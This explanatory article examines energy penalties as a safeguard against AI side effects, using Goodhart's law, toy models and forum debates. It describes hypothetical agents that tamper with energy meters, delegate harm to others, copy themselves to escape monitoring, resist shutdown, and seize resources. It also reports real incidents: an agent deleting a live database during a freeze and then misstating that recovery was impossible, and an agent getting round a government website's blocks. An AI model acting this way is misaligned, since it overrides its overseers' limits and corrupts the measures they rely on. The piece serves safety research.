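# Minimising energy as a proxy for avoiding side effects: Goodhart's law in agent design

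## What is the idea of limiting side effects by limiting energy?

An energy penalty is a proposed safeguard for artificial agents. The designer subtracts from the agent's score an amount proportional to the energy it uses, and hopes that an agent which has to economise on energy will do its task without disturbing much else. The proposal belongs to AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what their designers intend. It has no founding paper, but people have raised it on internet forums since the early 2010s, mostly as a question. The problem it addresses, unwanted side effects, is much better documented. The main reason to doubt the proposal comes from economists, who noticed in the 1970s that a quantity can be a good sign of something until somebody makes it a target.

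### Agents, rewards and side effects

In this literature, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions to score well on an objective. It may be a robot, a program that plays a game, or software that carries out tasks on a computer. The objective is usually a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to what happens. In reinforcement learning, a common way of training agents, the agent tries different actions and gradually shifts towards those that lead to higher numbers. Theoretical work often uses a utility function instead, which scores whole outcomes, but the difference hardly matters here because in both cases the agent has only the number to guide it.

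The designer's intended goal always includes more than the rule does. Someone who wants a box moved across the room also wants the room left intact, but wouldn't expect to have to say so. The rule is therefore a proxy objective, which is a measurable quantity that stands in for all or part of the intended goal.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) explains what can go wrong by describing a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box. A vase of water stands in its path, and the robot can either break it by going straight on or take slightly longer to go round it. Because the reward doesn't include the vase, the robot will probably go straight on, even if the advantage is tiny. Suppose the reward drops by 0.01 points for every second the job takes, and the detour adds two seconds. The robot then gains 0.02 points by breaking the vase and loses nothing.

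The broken vase is a side effect, meaning a change the agent makes to the world that its task did not require. Many side effects are harmless, such as the robot's wheels slightly warming the floor. Designers worry about the ones that somebody would have wanted to avoid.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used a different example in a talk at Stanford University in May 2016. In the transcript, MIRI's *AI Alignment*, he imagines a robot whose utility is 1 if a certain cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. In the Disney film *Fantasia*, an enchanted broom pours in bucket after bucket until the cauldron overflows. Yudkowsky grants that a cartoon is not evidence, but he thinks an overflow is a plausible result of even this modest-looking utility function.

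Part of his diagnosis is the same as in the vase example. The designer would take off ten points for a flooded workshop and a thousand or more for a death, but the robot's scoring includes neither penalty. The omission does little harm as long as the robot can only leave the cauldron full or empty, because both scorings rank the full cauldron higher. It matters once the robot is capable enough to have other options, such as continuing to pour after the cauldron is full.

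The rest of the diagnosis concerns the utility values of 1 and 0. The robot can never be certain that the cauldron is full, so it can always raise the probability a little by adding another bucket of water or, with powerful enough technology, enormous volumes of it. The utility function never makes stopping the better choice. Yudkowsky interprets the multiplying brooms in the film the same way, since an agent that builds other agents makes it slightly more likely that the cauldron gets filled even if something happens to the first agent.

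The two examples are usually given to make the same point, but the causes of harm differ. The vase breaks because the robot takes a shortcut, while the workshop floods because the robot does far too much. Both cases matter when designing a penalty on an agent's energy use.

### Why designers look for one general cost

A designer who thinks of the vase beforehand can subtract points for breaking it. Amodei and colleagues accepted this fix for vases, but doubted that anyone could identify and penalise every possible disruption, such as the electrical socket the robot might short out or the walls it might damage. A list of penalties covers only the side effects its writer foresaw. It also has to be rewritten for each new place and job, and it becomes less complete as the agent becomes more capable, because a more capable agent has more options that the writer never considered.

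A designer could look for a single penalty that covers all side effects. Amodei and colleagues gave two reasons why one might exist. First, different tasks can have similar side effects. For example, a painting robot and a cleaning robot do different work, but both should avoid knocking over furniture. Second, people have already arranged their surroundings more or less to suit themselves, so an arbitrary change is more likely to make things worse than better. If so, a designer can discourage change in general without knowing which changes people would mind. One possibility Amodei and colleagues raised was to give the agent a limited "budget" of impact to use on its task.

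Someone then has to define what counts as a change to the environment, and the formulas researchers have tried for this, known as impact measures, have problems of their own. Amodei and colleagues also noted that avoiding side effects is itself a proxy for avoiding harm to anyone's interests, and if everyone likes a side effect, there is no reason to prevent it. A designer who uses energy as a proxy for side effects therefore relies on two proxies, either of which can fail.

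### The energy penalty

Energy is attractive here because physics already supplies the unit. Nobody has to decide what a vase is worth, or whether a spinning fan counts as a changing room. The designer reads a meter and subtracts:

score = task reward − λ × energy used

The task reward is what the agent would earn without the penalty, for instance 1 point for a full cauldron. The energy used is the amount the designer counts against the agent, in joules or any other unit of energy. The penalty weight, λ (lambda), is the number of points the agent loses for each unit of energy. The designer has to choose this number because there is no natural way to convert joules into points.

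An example with invented numbers shows how the choice of λ affects the robot. Suppose a full cauldron is worth 1 point and carrying each bucket takes 2 kilojoules. The first bucket makes it 99% likely that the cauldron is full, and a second would make it 99.9% likely. Without a penalty, the robot keeps fetching buckets because each one slightly raises the expected reward. If λ is 0.01 points per kilojoule, the penalty is 0.02 points per bucket. The second bucket would add only 0.009 points of expected reward, so the robot stops after the first. If λ is 0.001, the penalty is 0.002 points per bucket, so the robot fetches the second but not the third, which could add at most 0.001. If λ is 1, the penalty for the first bucket is 2 points, which is more than a full cauldron is worth, so the robot does best by standing still and the cauldron stays empty.

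The penalty gives the robot a reason to stop, which the original utility function did not. The hard part for the designer is choosing a weight high enough that causing the flood lowers the robot's utility, but low enough that doing the task still raises it.

An energy budget, a fixed cap that the agent may not exceed, is closely related to the penalty but gives the agent different incentives. The agent has no reason to save energy until it reaches the cap, so a robot allowed 10 kilojoules has no reason to stop at one bucket when it could carry five. A penalty counts every joule from the start, but the agent can still use any amount of energy if the task reward is large enough to outweigh the penalty. People discussing the idea on forums sometimes switch between the two without saying so, and much of what they say in favour of one applies to the other.

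Both versions also depend on the phrase "energy used", which is ambiguous. A meter on the robot's battery records the energy its motors draw but not the energy released by a fire the robot starts with one match.

### Where the proposal came from

Users of LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and the risks of artificial intelligence, were discussing such limits in the early 2010s. One participant thought that an AI could answer many questions with only computing power and access to fairly static reference material, and that restricting it to those resources should not be difficult. Others talked about limiting the energy the AI consumed and, when that ran into trouble, wondered whether entropy would work better. Someone replied that the idea had come up on the forum before, and that nobody had yet found a version without either trivial loopholes or absurd consequences.

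The idea came up again in June 2022, in the *AGI Safety FAQ / all-dumb-questions-allowed thread*. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The thread's organiser had held back from questioning Yudkowsky about one of his essays for fear of seeming uninformed, and supposed that other readers were in the same position. Questions needed no prior knowledge or homework, and those of the form "but why can't we just do ABC?" were especially welcome.

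A user called akeshet asked one of these questions, prompted by Yudkowsky's talk. After the cauldron example, Yudkowsky discusses a possible remedy, which is to penalise the agent for how far everything in the world ends up from where it would have been had the agent done nothing. He then lists ways this fails. In one example from the MIRI transcript, an agent that cures a patient's cancer under such a penalty has an incentive to make sure the patient still dies, so that the death statistics stay the same.

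akeshet agreed that the distance penalty was vulnerable and asked about something more physical, a penalty on the additional energy consumed because of the agent's actions, or on the additional entropy they create. (Entropy measures, roughly, how far energy has dispersed into forms that can no longer do useful work. Burning fuel increases it.) The reason offered was that highly destructive acts typically consume a lot of energy, so that an agent which had to pay for energy would tend to keep away from them. akeshet put this forward as an intuition, and claimed only that the new penalties did not seem to have precisely the same weaknesses as the old one.

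Energy flows through a room whether or not a robot is in it, so akeshet's penalty would apply only to the additional energy, beyond what would flow under the null action, in which the agent does nothing. This is a more ambitious measure than a battery meter reading because it would count the energy released by a fire as well as the energy the agent used to strike the match, but it requires someone to work out what would have happened without the agent. A commenter in the thread called the idea good but raised two objections, one of which they considered fatal.

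Others have also argued for taking entropy into account. *The Strawberry Problem* is the forum's name for a puzzle of Yudkowsky's in which a powerful AI has to produce two strawberries identical down to their cells and then stop, without wrecking anything on the way. In the discussion around *Entropy production partially solves the Strawberry Problem*, one participant complained that the forum's usual model of an agent leaves out entropy and any management of physical resources, and called this "clearly a major issue". The complaint has some merit, since the cauldron robot can pour without end partly because its utility function ignores how much water, time and effort it uses, all of which are limited for a real machine.

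These conversations contain no experiments or proofs. The only support for the proposal is a generalisation from everyday experience, that wrecking things on a large scale takes a lot of energy. Demolition needs machinery, and flooding a place means moving a great deal of water. The generalisation fairly describes how people and their machines have mostly behaved up to now.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about UK monetary policy, gave a general reason for distrusting descriptions of that kind once somebody uses them. A statistical regularity will tend to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". For example, a government may notice that the money supply moves together with prices, and set a target for the money supply in order to control prices. Banks and their customers adjust to the new policy, and the relationship weakens.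 Critics later used the argument against Margaret Thatcher's government, which tried to run its monetary policy on such targets.

The familiar wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 about audits in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was that the more good exam results are expected, the less useful they are for telling students apart. Similarly, a short hospital stay is often a sign that treatment went well, but a hospital told to shorten stays can do so by sending patients home too early, and some of them come back as emergencies.

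In these cases people respond to the target, often knowingly. An artificial agent can game a target without any such awareness. It only has to search for the option that scores best, and some of the best-scoring options may be ones the designer would never have accepted. Amodei and colleagues describe a cleaning robot that earns reward when it finds no mess. It might clean the office, but it might also switch off its own vision or cover the mess with something opaque. Researchers use the term reward hacking for scoring well on the stated objective by means that fail the intended goal. This differs from the case of the vase, where the damage fell on something outside the objective, because here the agent corrupts the quantity the designer chose to measure.

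An energy penalty adds a second measured quantity to the objective, which the agent can also game. The penalty can also weaken the link between destruction and high energy use that justified it. People learned of that link in a world where hardly anyone was trying to get large results from as few joules as possible, but an agent under the penalty is trying to do this. If an act rearranges a great deal, uses very little energy and helps with the task, the penalty gives the agent a reason to prefer it to gentler acts that use more.

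Energy may be a poor proxy from the start, or it may become one as optimisation pressure increases, that is, as the agent or its training searches harder for options that score well. Whether it is suitable at the start depends on whether the low-energy acts an agent would ordinarily consider avoid side effects. If some of those acts do serious harm, even a weak agent will expose the fault. But a penalty can also give the right answer in every case its designer tries, as the cauldron's 1 and 0 did while the robot had only two options, and go wrong when a stronger agent finds a third.

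## Which side effects does an energy penalty prevent, and which does it miss?

An energy penalty works best against plans that are far too large for the task, since bigger physical changes generally take more energy. Raising a cubic metre of water by one metre, for example, takes about 10,000 joules even with a perfect pump. A robot that floods a workshop therefore loses many more points than one that fills a cauldron and stops.

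When the task reward is capped, the penalty also caps how much energy the agent will choose to use. Suppose the reward cannot exceed 100 points, doing nothing scores 0, and the penalty rate λ is 0.001 points per joule. A plan that uses more than 100,000 joules then loses more than 100 points, so it scores less than doing nothing. In general, the energy cap is the highest possible reward divided by λ. The penalty rules out every plan above this cap, including plans the designer did not foresee, which a list of forbidden disruptions cannot do.

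The ceiling on total energy use disappears if the reward can grow without limit. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for every paperclip it makes, and each takes 500 joules. With the same λ, the penalty subtracts half a point per paperclip, so the agent still gains half a point from each one. It keeps making them until another would take more than 1,000 joules.

### Fewer reasons to acquire resources

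The penalty may also weaken an agent's incentive to gather resources before it starts its task. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that highly capable systems would tend to amass resources whatever their goals were, because energy, matter and computing power help with almost anything. In a well-known example, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, speculated that a machine trying to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, might consume the Earth to build supercomputers that search for a proof.

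*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) turns Omohundro's argument into a mathematical model. The model splits the universe into regions. At each step the agent divides its resources among the regions and acts in each one, and its actions can use up or produce resources. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it places on the final state of each region. It is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there changes its utility.

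Their main theorem concerns a region to which the agent is indifferent. Suppose the agent can take resources from the region by a method that returns at least the resources it uses, as solar panels return the energy used to make them, and that these resources would let it achieve more elsewhere than it could without them. Then every optimal strategy takes resources from the region. A strategy that leaves the region alone can do no better than the best outcome available without outside resources, and by assumption the agent has a better option, so that strategy cannot be optimal. The agent will also take resources from a region it cares about a little, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than the most the region's state could matter to it.

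Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy world called the Bit Universe, where each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which releases one unit of energy and leaves that bit permanently disordered. It can also use one unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1 or back. Its utility is the number of 1s, weighted by region. If one region has zero weight, and the other regions start with at least as many 0s as that region has bits, the agent burns all of that region's bits or all but one. In a region it values, it turns bits into 1s and burns most of the rest. Anyone who lived in either kind of region and liked the original pattern would lose it.

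They think the Earth would be worth stripping in the same way. Each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the plants and other living matter on it hold roughly another 100 million joules of chemical energy. More energy is available in space, but an agent that could use both sources would still strip the Earth unless doing so took more energy than it yielded.

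Benson-Tilsen and Soares's Bit Universe has no energy penalty, but one is easy to add. Suppose three regions have weights of 0, 1 and 5, and the agent loses 2 points for each unit of energy it uses. In the region weighted 5, the agent still flips 0s to 1s, because each flip gains 5 points and loses 2. In the region weighted 1, each flip would lose it a point overall, so it leaves the 0s as they are. It now needs less energy, so it has less reason to burn the region it doesn't value. If the penalty rises above 5 points per unit, no flip is worth making and the agent has no reason to burn anything.

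The strongest case for an energy penalty is that it reduces the agent's use for energy, and with it the motive to seize energy from other people, without the designer having to specify who lives where or what they value. However, Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems assume an agent that always finds the best strategy, which they acknowledge no practical system can do. The theorems describe what an agent would do if it could work out how, so this benefit applies mostly to agents much more capable than those in use.

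The protection is also partial. With a penalty of 2 points, the agent still burns some bits, and it takes them from places whose state doesn't affect its score. The model's "resources" also cover much more than energy, including technology. Money, passwords and permission to use other people's computers are useful for almost any goal, and an agent can acquire them with very few joules. The agent would lose many points for Minsky's supercomputers but hardly any for stealing a password. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a thesis on building agents that have limited impact and do not seek power, therefore uses a method based on what an agent becomes able to do, not on how much energy it uses.

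### Four plans for moving a box

The limits of the penalty already show in a small household task. The following example uses invented numbers. A robot has to carry a box across a room, and a vase stands on the direct path. The robot has four plans:

- Plan A is to do nothing.
- Plan B is to walk round the vase.
- Plan C is to walk straight through it.
- Plan D is to build a pumping system that floods the house and floats the box into place, slightly more accurately than the robot could set it down.

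The damage column gives the harm as the designer would judge it, in the same points as the reward. The agent's score does not include damage. The last four columns give this score, the reward minus λ times the energy, for four values of λ in points per joule.

| Plan | Reward | Energy (J) | Damage | λ = 0 | λ = 0.001 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
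| B: round the vase | 100 | 120 | 0 | 100 | 99.88 | −20 | −140 |
| C: through the vase | 100 | 80 | 50 | 100 | 99.92 | 20 | −60 |
| D: flood the house | 101 | 50,000 | 500 | 101 | 51 | −49,899 | −99,899 |

With no penalty, the robot floods the house because doing so earns one extra point. Flooding the house takes 49,920 joules more than walking through the vase, so the robot switches to walking through the vase once λ is above 1/49,920, or about 0.00002. That route takes 80 joules and earns 100 points, so the robot keeps taking it until λ reaches 100/80, or 1.25. Above that, the penalty outweighs the reward and the robot does nothing.

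No positive λ makes the robot walk round the vase. Plans B and C earn the same reward, but B uses 40 joules more, so it scores 40λ points less. At λ = 0 the two plans tie, but the plan that causes the flood scores higher than either.

The penalty still helps the designer a good deal. The designer values each outcome at its reward minus its damage, which gives −399 points for the flood, 50 for the broken vase and 100 for the careful walk. By moving the robot from the flood to the broken vase, the penalty gains the designer 449 points, but it doesn't gain the other 50 that the careful walk would add. The sizes of these gains depend on the invented numbers.

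The penalty can also make things worse. If the robot has no pumps and cannot flood the house, without a penalty it is indifferent between going round the vase and going through it, but any penalty gives it a reason to break the vase.

The penalty discourages the flood because it uses more energy than the harmless plan, and encourages breaking the vase because that uses less. Sometimes the careful plan also uses less energy, and then the penalty favours it. For example, a car driven slowly burns less fuel and does less harm in a crash. But taking care often means going further, checking twice or making a copy first, all of which use energy.

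### Choosing the weight, or a budget

In this example, a wide range of λ values prevents the flood and still gets the box moved, with the highest more than 60,000 times the lowest. But a designer who sees the vase break may well raise λ, thinking that the robot needs a stronger incentive to behave. This only increases the advantage of breaking the vase, from 0.04 points at λ = 0.001 to 40 points at λ = 1. If the designer keeps raising λ, the robot eventually stops moving.

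Choosing λ becomes harder when the robot has several jobs. Boiling a litre of water from room temperature takes about 335,000 joules. At λ = 0.001, which is high enough to prevent the flood, a robot offered 100 points to make tea would incur a penalty of 335 points, so it refuses. Heating the water for a bath takes nearly 16 million joules. For the robot to run a bath for 100 points, λ has to be below about 0.000006. At that weight, the penalty no longer stops the robot carrying the box from flooding the house.

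The designer could set a separate λ for each job, but would then have to estimate how much energy each job should take. A single general penalty was attractive because it seemed to avoid this case-by-case work.

Setting the penalty at the market price of energy would not work either. At 20 US cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for the flood costs about a third of a cent. If moving the box is worth ten dollars, so that each point is worth ten cents, the market price corresponds to a λ of about 0.0000006, roughly 36 times too low to prevent the flood. People and companies already pay for their energy, and the bill usually has little influence on whether they damage something.

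A hard energy budget has much the same defect as the penalty. With a cap of 50,000 joules or more, the robot floods the house. With a cap from 120 joules up to that level, it can go round the vase or through it, and both routes earn 100 points, so the budget gives it no reason to go round. With a cap between 80 and 120 joules, it can move the box only by going through the vase. Below 80 joules, the robot cannot move the box.

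The budget does have one advantage, since an agent that is indifferent between the two routes is better than one that prefers the route that breaks the vase. But any slight reason to hurry, such as the penalty for taking longer in the example from Amodei and colleagues, makes the agent take the shorter route and break the vase. Adding an energy penalty to the budget would have the same effect.

### Why joules do not track harm

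A designer cannot expect to fix these problems by choosing a better weight for the energy penalty, because harmful acts do not reliably take more energy than harmless ones.

A robot can tip a vase off a shelf with a push of a few joules, while boiling a litre of water for tea takes over 300,000. At any λ, the penalty for making the tea is about a hundred thousand times the penalty for breaking the vase, whether the vase came from a supermarket or a museum. The energy needed to move or heat an object depends on physical quantities such as its mass and temperature, whereas the harm in losing it depends on what it means to somebody and whether they can replace it.

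Most of the energy that breaks the vase came from whoever lifted it onto the shelf, and the robot only releases it. Many harmful acts work this way. Someone who opens a farm gate uses a few joules, and the cattle then walk onto the road under their own power. Opening a sluice can drain a reservoir. Sending a false evacuation order takes almost no energy, but it may lead thousands of people to start their cars.

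How much of this an energy penalty covers depends on whose energy the designer counts. A meter on the robot misses all of it. akeshet's broader measure would cover the reservoir and the cars, if someone could work out what would otherwise have happened. But some harms involve little energy from beginning to end, such as a leaked medical secret, the loss of the only copy of a photograph, or a changed name on a property deed, so the penalty for them would be small however the designer counted energy.

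An agent penalised only for its own energy use has an incentive to get others to do the work. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, a forum post about penalties on an agent's effects, describes the general dilemma. If the penalty covers everything that happens around the agent, the agent has an incentive to stop other people from acting. If the penalty leaves out what others do, the agent has an incentive to get them to do its "dirty work". The designer of an energy penalty faces the same choice. For example, if a robot is penalised for the energy it uses to demolish a wall but not for a contractor's fuel, it can reduce its penalty by emailing the contractor to do the demolition.

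The commenter in the AGI safety FAQ thread considered a broader objection fatal. Many courses of action increase entropy very little and still rearrange the world completely, so a penalty on entropy would have trouble stopping an AI from breaking things that matter to people. The objection applies to energy too. When a robot carries a box across a level floor, the box ends up at the same height, and in principle the move needs almost no net energy. The energy the robot does use is lost to friction and heat in its motors. The same is true of moving every book in a library to the wrong shelf at the same height. Large changes therefore usually take a lot of energy partly because present machines are inefficient.

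The commenter also pointed out that entropy increases whether or not the agent acts. Sunlight that falls on bare rock turns into heat. If an agent uses the sunlight to run machines first, the energy still ends up as heat, so the total entropy may hardly differ even though the machines have done a great deal of work. The designer could try to penalise only the changes the agent causes, by comparing them with what would happen under the null action. The commenter expected such patches to fail as well, because the agent would still search for any weakness the designer had overlooked.

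The objection is convincing against the claim that an energy penalty keeps an agent from disturbing the world. It is weaker against the claim that the penalty rules out some very large plans. Lifting a mountain or melting a thousand tonnes of steel takes a great deal of energy however cleverly the agent does it, so the penalty discourages both.

### Harm done by software agents

Software agents rarely need to lift or melt anything, because they work by sending commands to computers. A command that destroys something valuable need not use more electricity than a harmless one. Two incidents illustrate how much trouble an agent can cause with very little energy. They do not test an energy penalty, because neither agent is known to have been working under one.

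In July 2025, the technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an AI agent from Replit, a maker of software development tools. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live company database during a "code and action freeze", which was meant to prevent any changes to live systems. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent's replies described the loss as months of work destroyed in seconds and wrongly stated that Lemkin could not restore the data by rolling the system back. He recovered the data manually. The details come largely from Lemkin's own social media posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called this unacceptable.

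By a rough calculation, an energy penalty would have done little to discourage the deletion. Suppose the computers running the agent draw 500 watts and the deletion takes ten seconds. It then uses 5,000 joules, while an hour of ordinary programming on the same computers uses 1.8 million. If an hour's work is worth 100 points, the penalty weight λ has to be below about 0.000056 for the agent to work at all, and the penalty for the deletion is then less than 0.3 points. The agent would have avoided this penalty by obeying the freeze, but the penalty is far too small to matter if the agent expects any real gain from going ahead.

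Masad announced new safeguards, including automatic separation of development databases from live ones and a planning-only mode for the agent. These measures restrict what the agent can do, so their effect does not depend on how much energy a deletion uses.

The other incident happened in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It obtained public and non-public data from a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, after failing to get non-public data from another Australian health body. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the agent had found a way round the site's repeated attempts to block it.

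The direct harm seems to have been small. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, and Australia's defence minister said the portal held only aggregated data. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents* reports that Albanese called the privacy consequences minor.

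The consequences for other people were much larger. OpenAI identified the incident in August, in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs, and emailed the responsible agency, Services Australia, on 10 September. The agency's security analysts then worked overnight to investigate, according to Information Age. The government set up a task force and ordered a rapid review. In November it accepted all of the review's recommendations, and Albanese announced plans for mandatory incident reporting and a new AI regulator (The Standard, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*). The government has also switched the portal off for good and is moving its public data to another site, according to the Albanian outlet 24-ore (*Australia forcon mbikëqyrjen e inteligjencës artificiale pas shkeljes së faqes qeveritare*). A meter on the agent would not have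 recorded the time and energy that people and machines spent on all of this.

The breach is more like the walk through the vase than the flood. The agent had a modest research task and should have respected the obstacle in its way. An energy penalty would have given it some reason to give up when the site first blocked it, since stopping uses less energy than trying again. But the penalty would have given it the same reason to abandon a legitimate search after one failed attempt. And if getting round the block was the quickest way to an answer, a penalty low enough to keep the agent working would have favoured the break-in over a longer search of public sources.

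## What counts as energy the agent has used?

The box-moving example gave each plan a single energy figure, but there are several ways to count the joules a plan uses. An agent under an energy penalty gains from every joule its designer forgets to count. Physics can determine what sort of thing an agent uses up, but not whose use should count towards its penalty.

### Free energy and entropy

Strictly speaking, a robot uses up free energy, which is energy that can do work, rather than energy itself. If it drives round a room until its battery is flat, every joule that left the battery still exists as slight warmth in the floor, the air and the motors, but that warmth is too spread out to do work.

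Engineers often work with a close relative of free energy called exergy, the most work anyone could get out of a system before it settles into balance with its surroundings. Every real process destroys some exergy and produces entropy. The Gouy-Stodola theorem connects the two amounts, and Thermopedia, an engineering reference work, uses it to calculate the work lost:

lost work = T₀ × entropy produced

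Here T₀ is the temperature of the surroundings, measured from absolute zero. In a room at 20 °C it is 293 kelvins, so producing one joule per kelvin of entropy loses 293 joules of work. If consuming energy means destroying free energy, akeshet's two suggestions are the same penalty in different units, as long as T₀ stays constant.

A kettle shows the difference between energy and free energy. Bringing a litre of water to the boil takes about 335,000 joules of electricity, and if no heat leaks out, all of that energy is still in the water. But even a perfect engine could turn only about 39,000 of those joules back into work. The kettle destroys the rest of the free energy by turning electricity into heat.

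It makes sense to penalise an agent for using free energy because nobody can recover it afterwards. *Towards a New Impact Measure* contrasts making one paperclip with turning the whole planet into paperclips. People might eventually undo the second change, but they would never recover the free energy it used.

The designer still has to choose between penalising the agent when it draws free energy and penalising it when it destroys free energy. Suppose a robot draws 1,000 kilojoules from the mains and stores them in batteries that waste a tenth. It has destroyed only 100 kilojoules, but nobody else can use the 900 that remain. An energy penalty is partly meant to discourage this kind of hoarding, and penalising destruction alone would do little about it. Penalising what the agent draws is stricter, and an ordinary electricity meter can measure the amount.

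### Four ways to count

Suppose a robot has to raise a cubic metre of water into a garden pond, which takes it 10 kilojoules. Its designer could count the energy in at least four ways:

- **Own meter:** the energy the robot draws from its own supply.
- **With helpers:** the robot's energy plus that of everyone and everything working for it.
- **Net change:** the world's energy use minus what it would have been under the null action.
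- **Net change with a floor:** the same difference, but with anything below zero counted as zero.

The table uses invented figures to show how many kilojoules each method would count for four plans. The contractor burns 20,000 kilojoules of diesel on the drive. The reading lamp would have used 10 kilojoules that evening, and the neighbour's fridge 3,600 over the day.

| Plan | Own meter | With helpers | Net change | Net change with a floor |
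|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump the water | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Email a contractor | 0.1 | 0.1 or about 20,000 | about 20,000 | about 20,000 |
| Pump, and switch off a reading lamp | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Pump, and unplug a neighbour's fridge | 10 | 10 | −3,590 | 0 |

Simply pumping the water is never the only cheapest plan. Under every method, some other plan costs the robot the same or less.

### The agent's own meter

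A meter on the robot's supply is easy to install, but the robot can get round it by drawing power from somewhere else. It might use a neighbour's socket, or siphon water from a tank further up the hill instead of running a pump. It could also use a source that is hard to notice and that no electricity meter records. *The Gouy-Stodola Theorem and the derivation of exergy revised* (2020) cites an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that generated electricity from the daily rise and fall of the air temperature, with no other energy input.

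The robot could also tamper with the meter, a simple case of reward hacking. At λ = 0.001 points per joule, a reading of 10 kilojoules carries a 10-point penalty, so the robot gains 10 points by resetting the reading to zero. Raising λ strengthens the incentive to tamper, because the gain grows in proportion. A sealed meter outside the robot's control would prevent the tampering, but the robot could still use the neighbour's socket.

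### The agent and its helpers

Counting the energy used by helpers is meant to stop the agent from passing its work to others. This loophole came up in an early LessWrong thread about Oracle AIs, systems that only answer questions. The Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford University, had asked the forum's users what would be safe to ask an Oracle. One user suggested beginning each question with the condition that the Oracle use no more than 100 kilowatt-hours in total. The user could not think of a really dangerous way around this limit but assumed that some existed.

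Someone replied that an AI could reorganise a lot of the world with 100 kilowatt-hours. It could also use them to create a new entity that would do the work and bring back the answer. The allowance is indeed generous. It equals 360 million joules, enough to flood the house in the box-moving example 7,200 times, and costs about 20 dollars at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour.

The word "total" was presumably meant to include energy used by the agent's helpers, but the designer has to specify who or what counts as a helper. A contractor whom the agent pays clearly does. It is less clear whether to count a neighbour who helps out of kindness, or a program that the agent wrote and that keeps running after somebody switches the agent off. Counting only paid helpers would let the agent persuade people to help for free, while counting everyone whose behaviour it affects may include most of the people it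 ever deals with.

The designer also has to decide how far back along the energy supply to count. A gas-fired power station burns roughly two joules of fuel for every joule of electricity it delivers. Another user in the Oracle thread imagined asking an Oracle whether it would use more than 10²⁷ atoms to answer a question, and noted that it might answer yes if it counted the sun as an indirect source of its power.

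### A street lamp with a resource budget

In a separate LessWrong exchange about a street lamp run by an AI, a user tried to define an agent's resource use by its purpose. The AI's goal was a constant level of light. The user, writing as an engineer, found that goal unnatural and would have specified a broad acceptable band instead. They would also be surprised to see a street lamp planning to destroy the sun. Someone replied that the lamp would still wipe out humanity, because people might decommission it and were using up energy it would need later.

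The engineer then proposed a utility function:

utility = F(light at the detector) − G(resources used)

F is flat across the acceptable band and falls smoothly on either side. F covers only the next five years, after which the lamp's owners expect to reconsider the system. G is convex, so each further unit of resources adds at least as large a penalty as the one before, and usually a larger one. The engineer accepted that this lamp would resist being switched off early and would consider the risk of asteroids. But considering risks uses resources too, so the lamp would stop once it expected no countermeasure to be worth the resources, and it might even pass up a plan that was certain to work.

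As in the previous section, the cap on the reward also limits the resources the lamp will use. But the limit applies only to resources that G counts, and another user suggested ways around it. The lamp might make money on the stock market and buy a generator, so that its own thinking used nothing that G counts. It could then take over the world to protect the generators on all its lamps. If an internal monitor tracked its resource use, it could arrange for a copy of itself without the monitor. The user conceded that so much thinking might use more resources than it was worth, but doubted that this would hold for projects of a realistic size.

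The engineer replied that G should cover all "resources directed towards this goal", whether or not they came from the utility company. Money made on the stock market would count when the lamp spent it. The engineer admitted that this would be hard to define in terms a machine could use, but argued that an AI able to devise such schemes must already understand causes well enough to have solved the problem. The objector found this plausible, provided the lamp also counted the resources of a copy of itself that ignored costs and hid its activities from the original.

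The reply deals with the generator. It also deals with the copy if the lamp scores each plan by an accurate forecast of all the energy the plan will use, including what the copy uses. But if the lamp learns from recorded readings, those readings omit the copy's consumption, so the lamp is not penalised for it.

The engineer's appeal to the AI's understanding is weaker. Even if the lamp knew exactly which resources serve its goal, it would lose points only for those that G counts, so its designer would still have to build the right definition into G.

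Even the right definition would miss many side effects. If the lamp's wiring sets fire to a house, the energy the fire releases would not count, because it is not directed towards the lamp's goals. The definition would stop the agent from avoiding the penalty by delegating, but it would leave out accidents, which the penalty was partly meant to prevent.

Because the penalty is convex, the lamp can also reduce it by dividing a job among copies of itself, unless the designer adds up their energy before calculating the penalty. Suppose the penalty in points is the square of the kilojoules used, divided by 100. One lamp that uses 100 kilojoules loses 100 points, while ten copies that use 10 kilojoules each lose 1 point apiece, or 10 in total.

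### Credit for other people's savings

akeshet's kind of measure, the net change in the world's energy use, avoids the need for a list of helpers. The trouble is that the result can be negative. If the agent makes the world use less energy than it otherwise would have, subtracting the penalty adds points to its score.

At λ = 0.001, unplugging the neighbour's fridge for a day earns the robot 3,600 points. If the pond is worth 100 points, the robot scores more by looking for other fridges to unplug, and it would score far more by cutting the power to a hospital or a steelworks.

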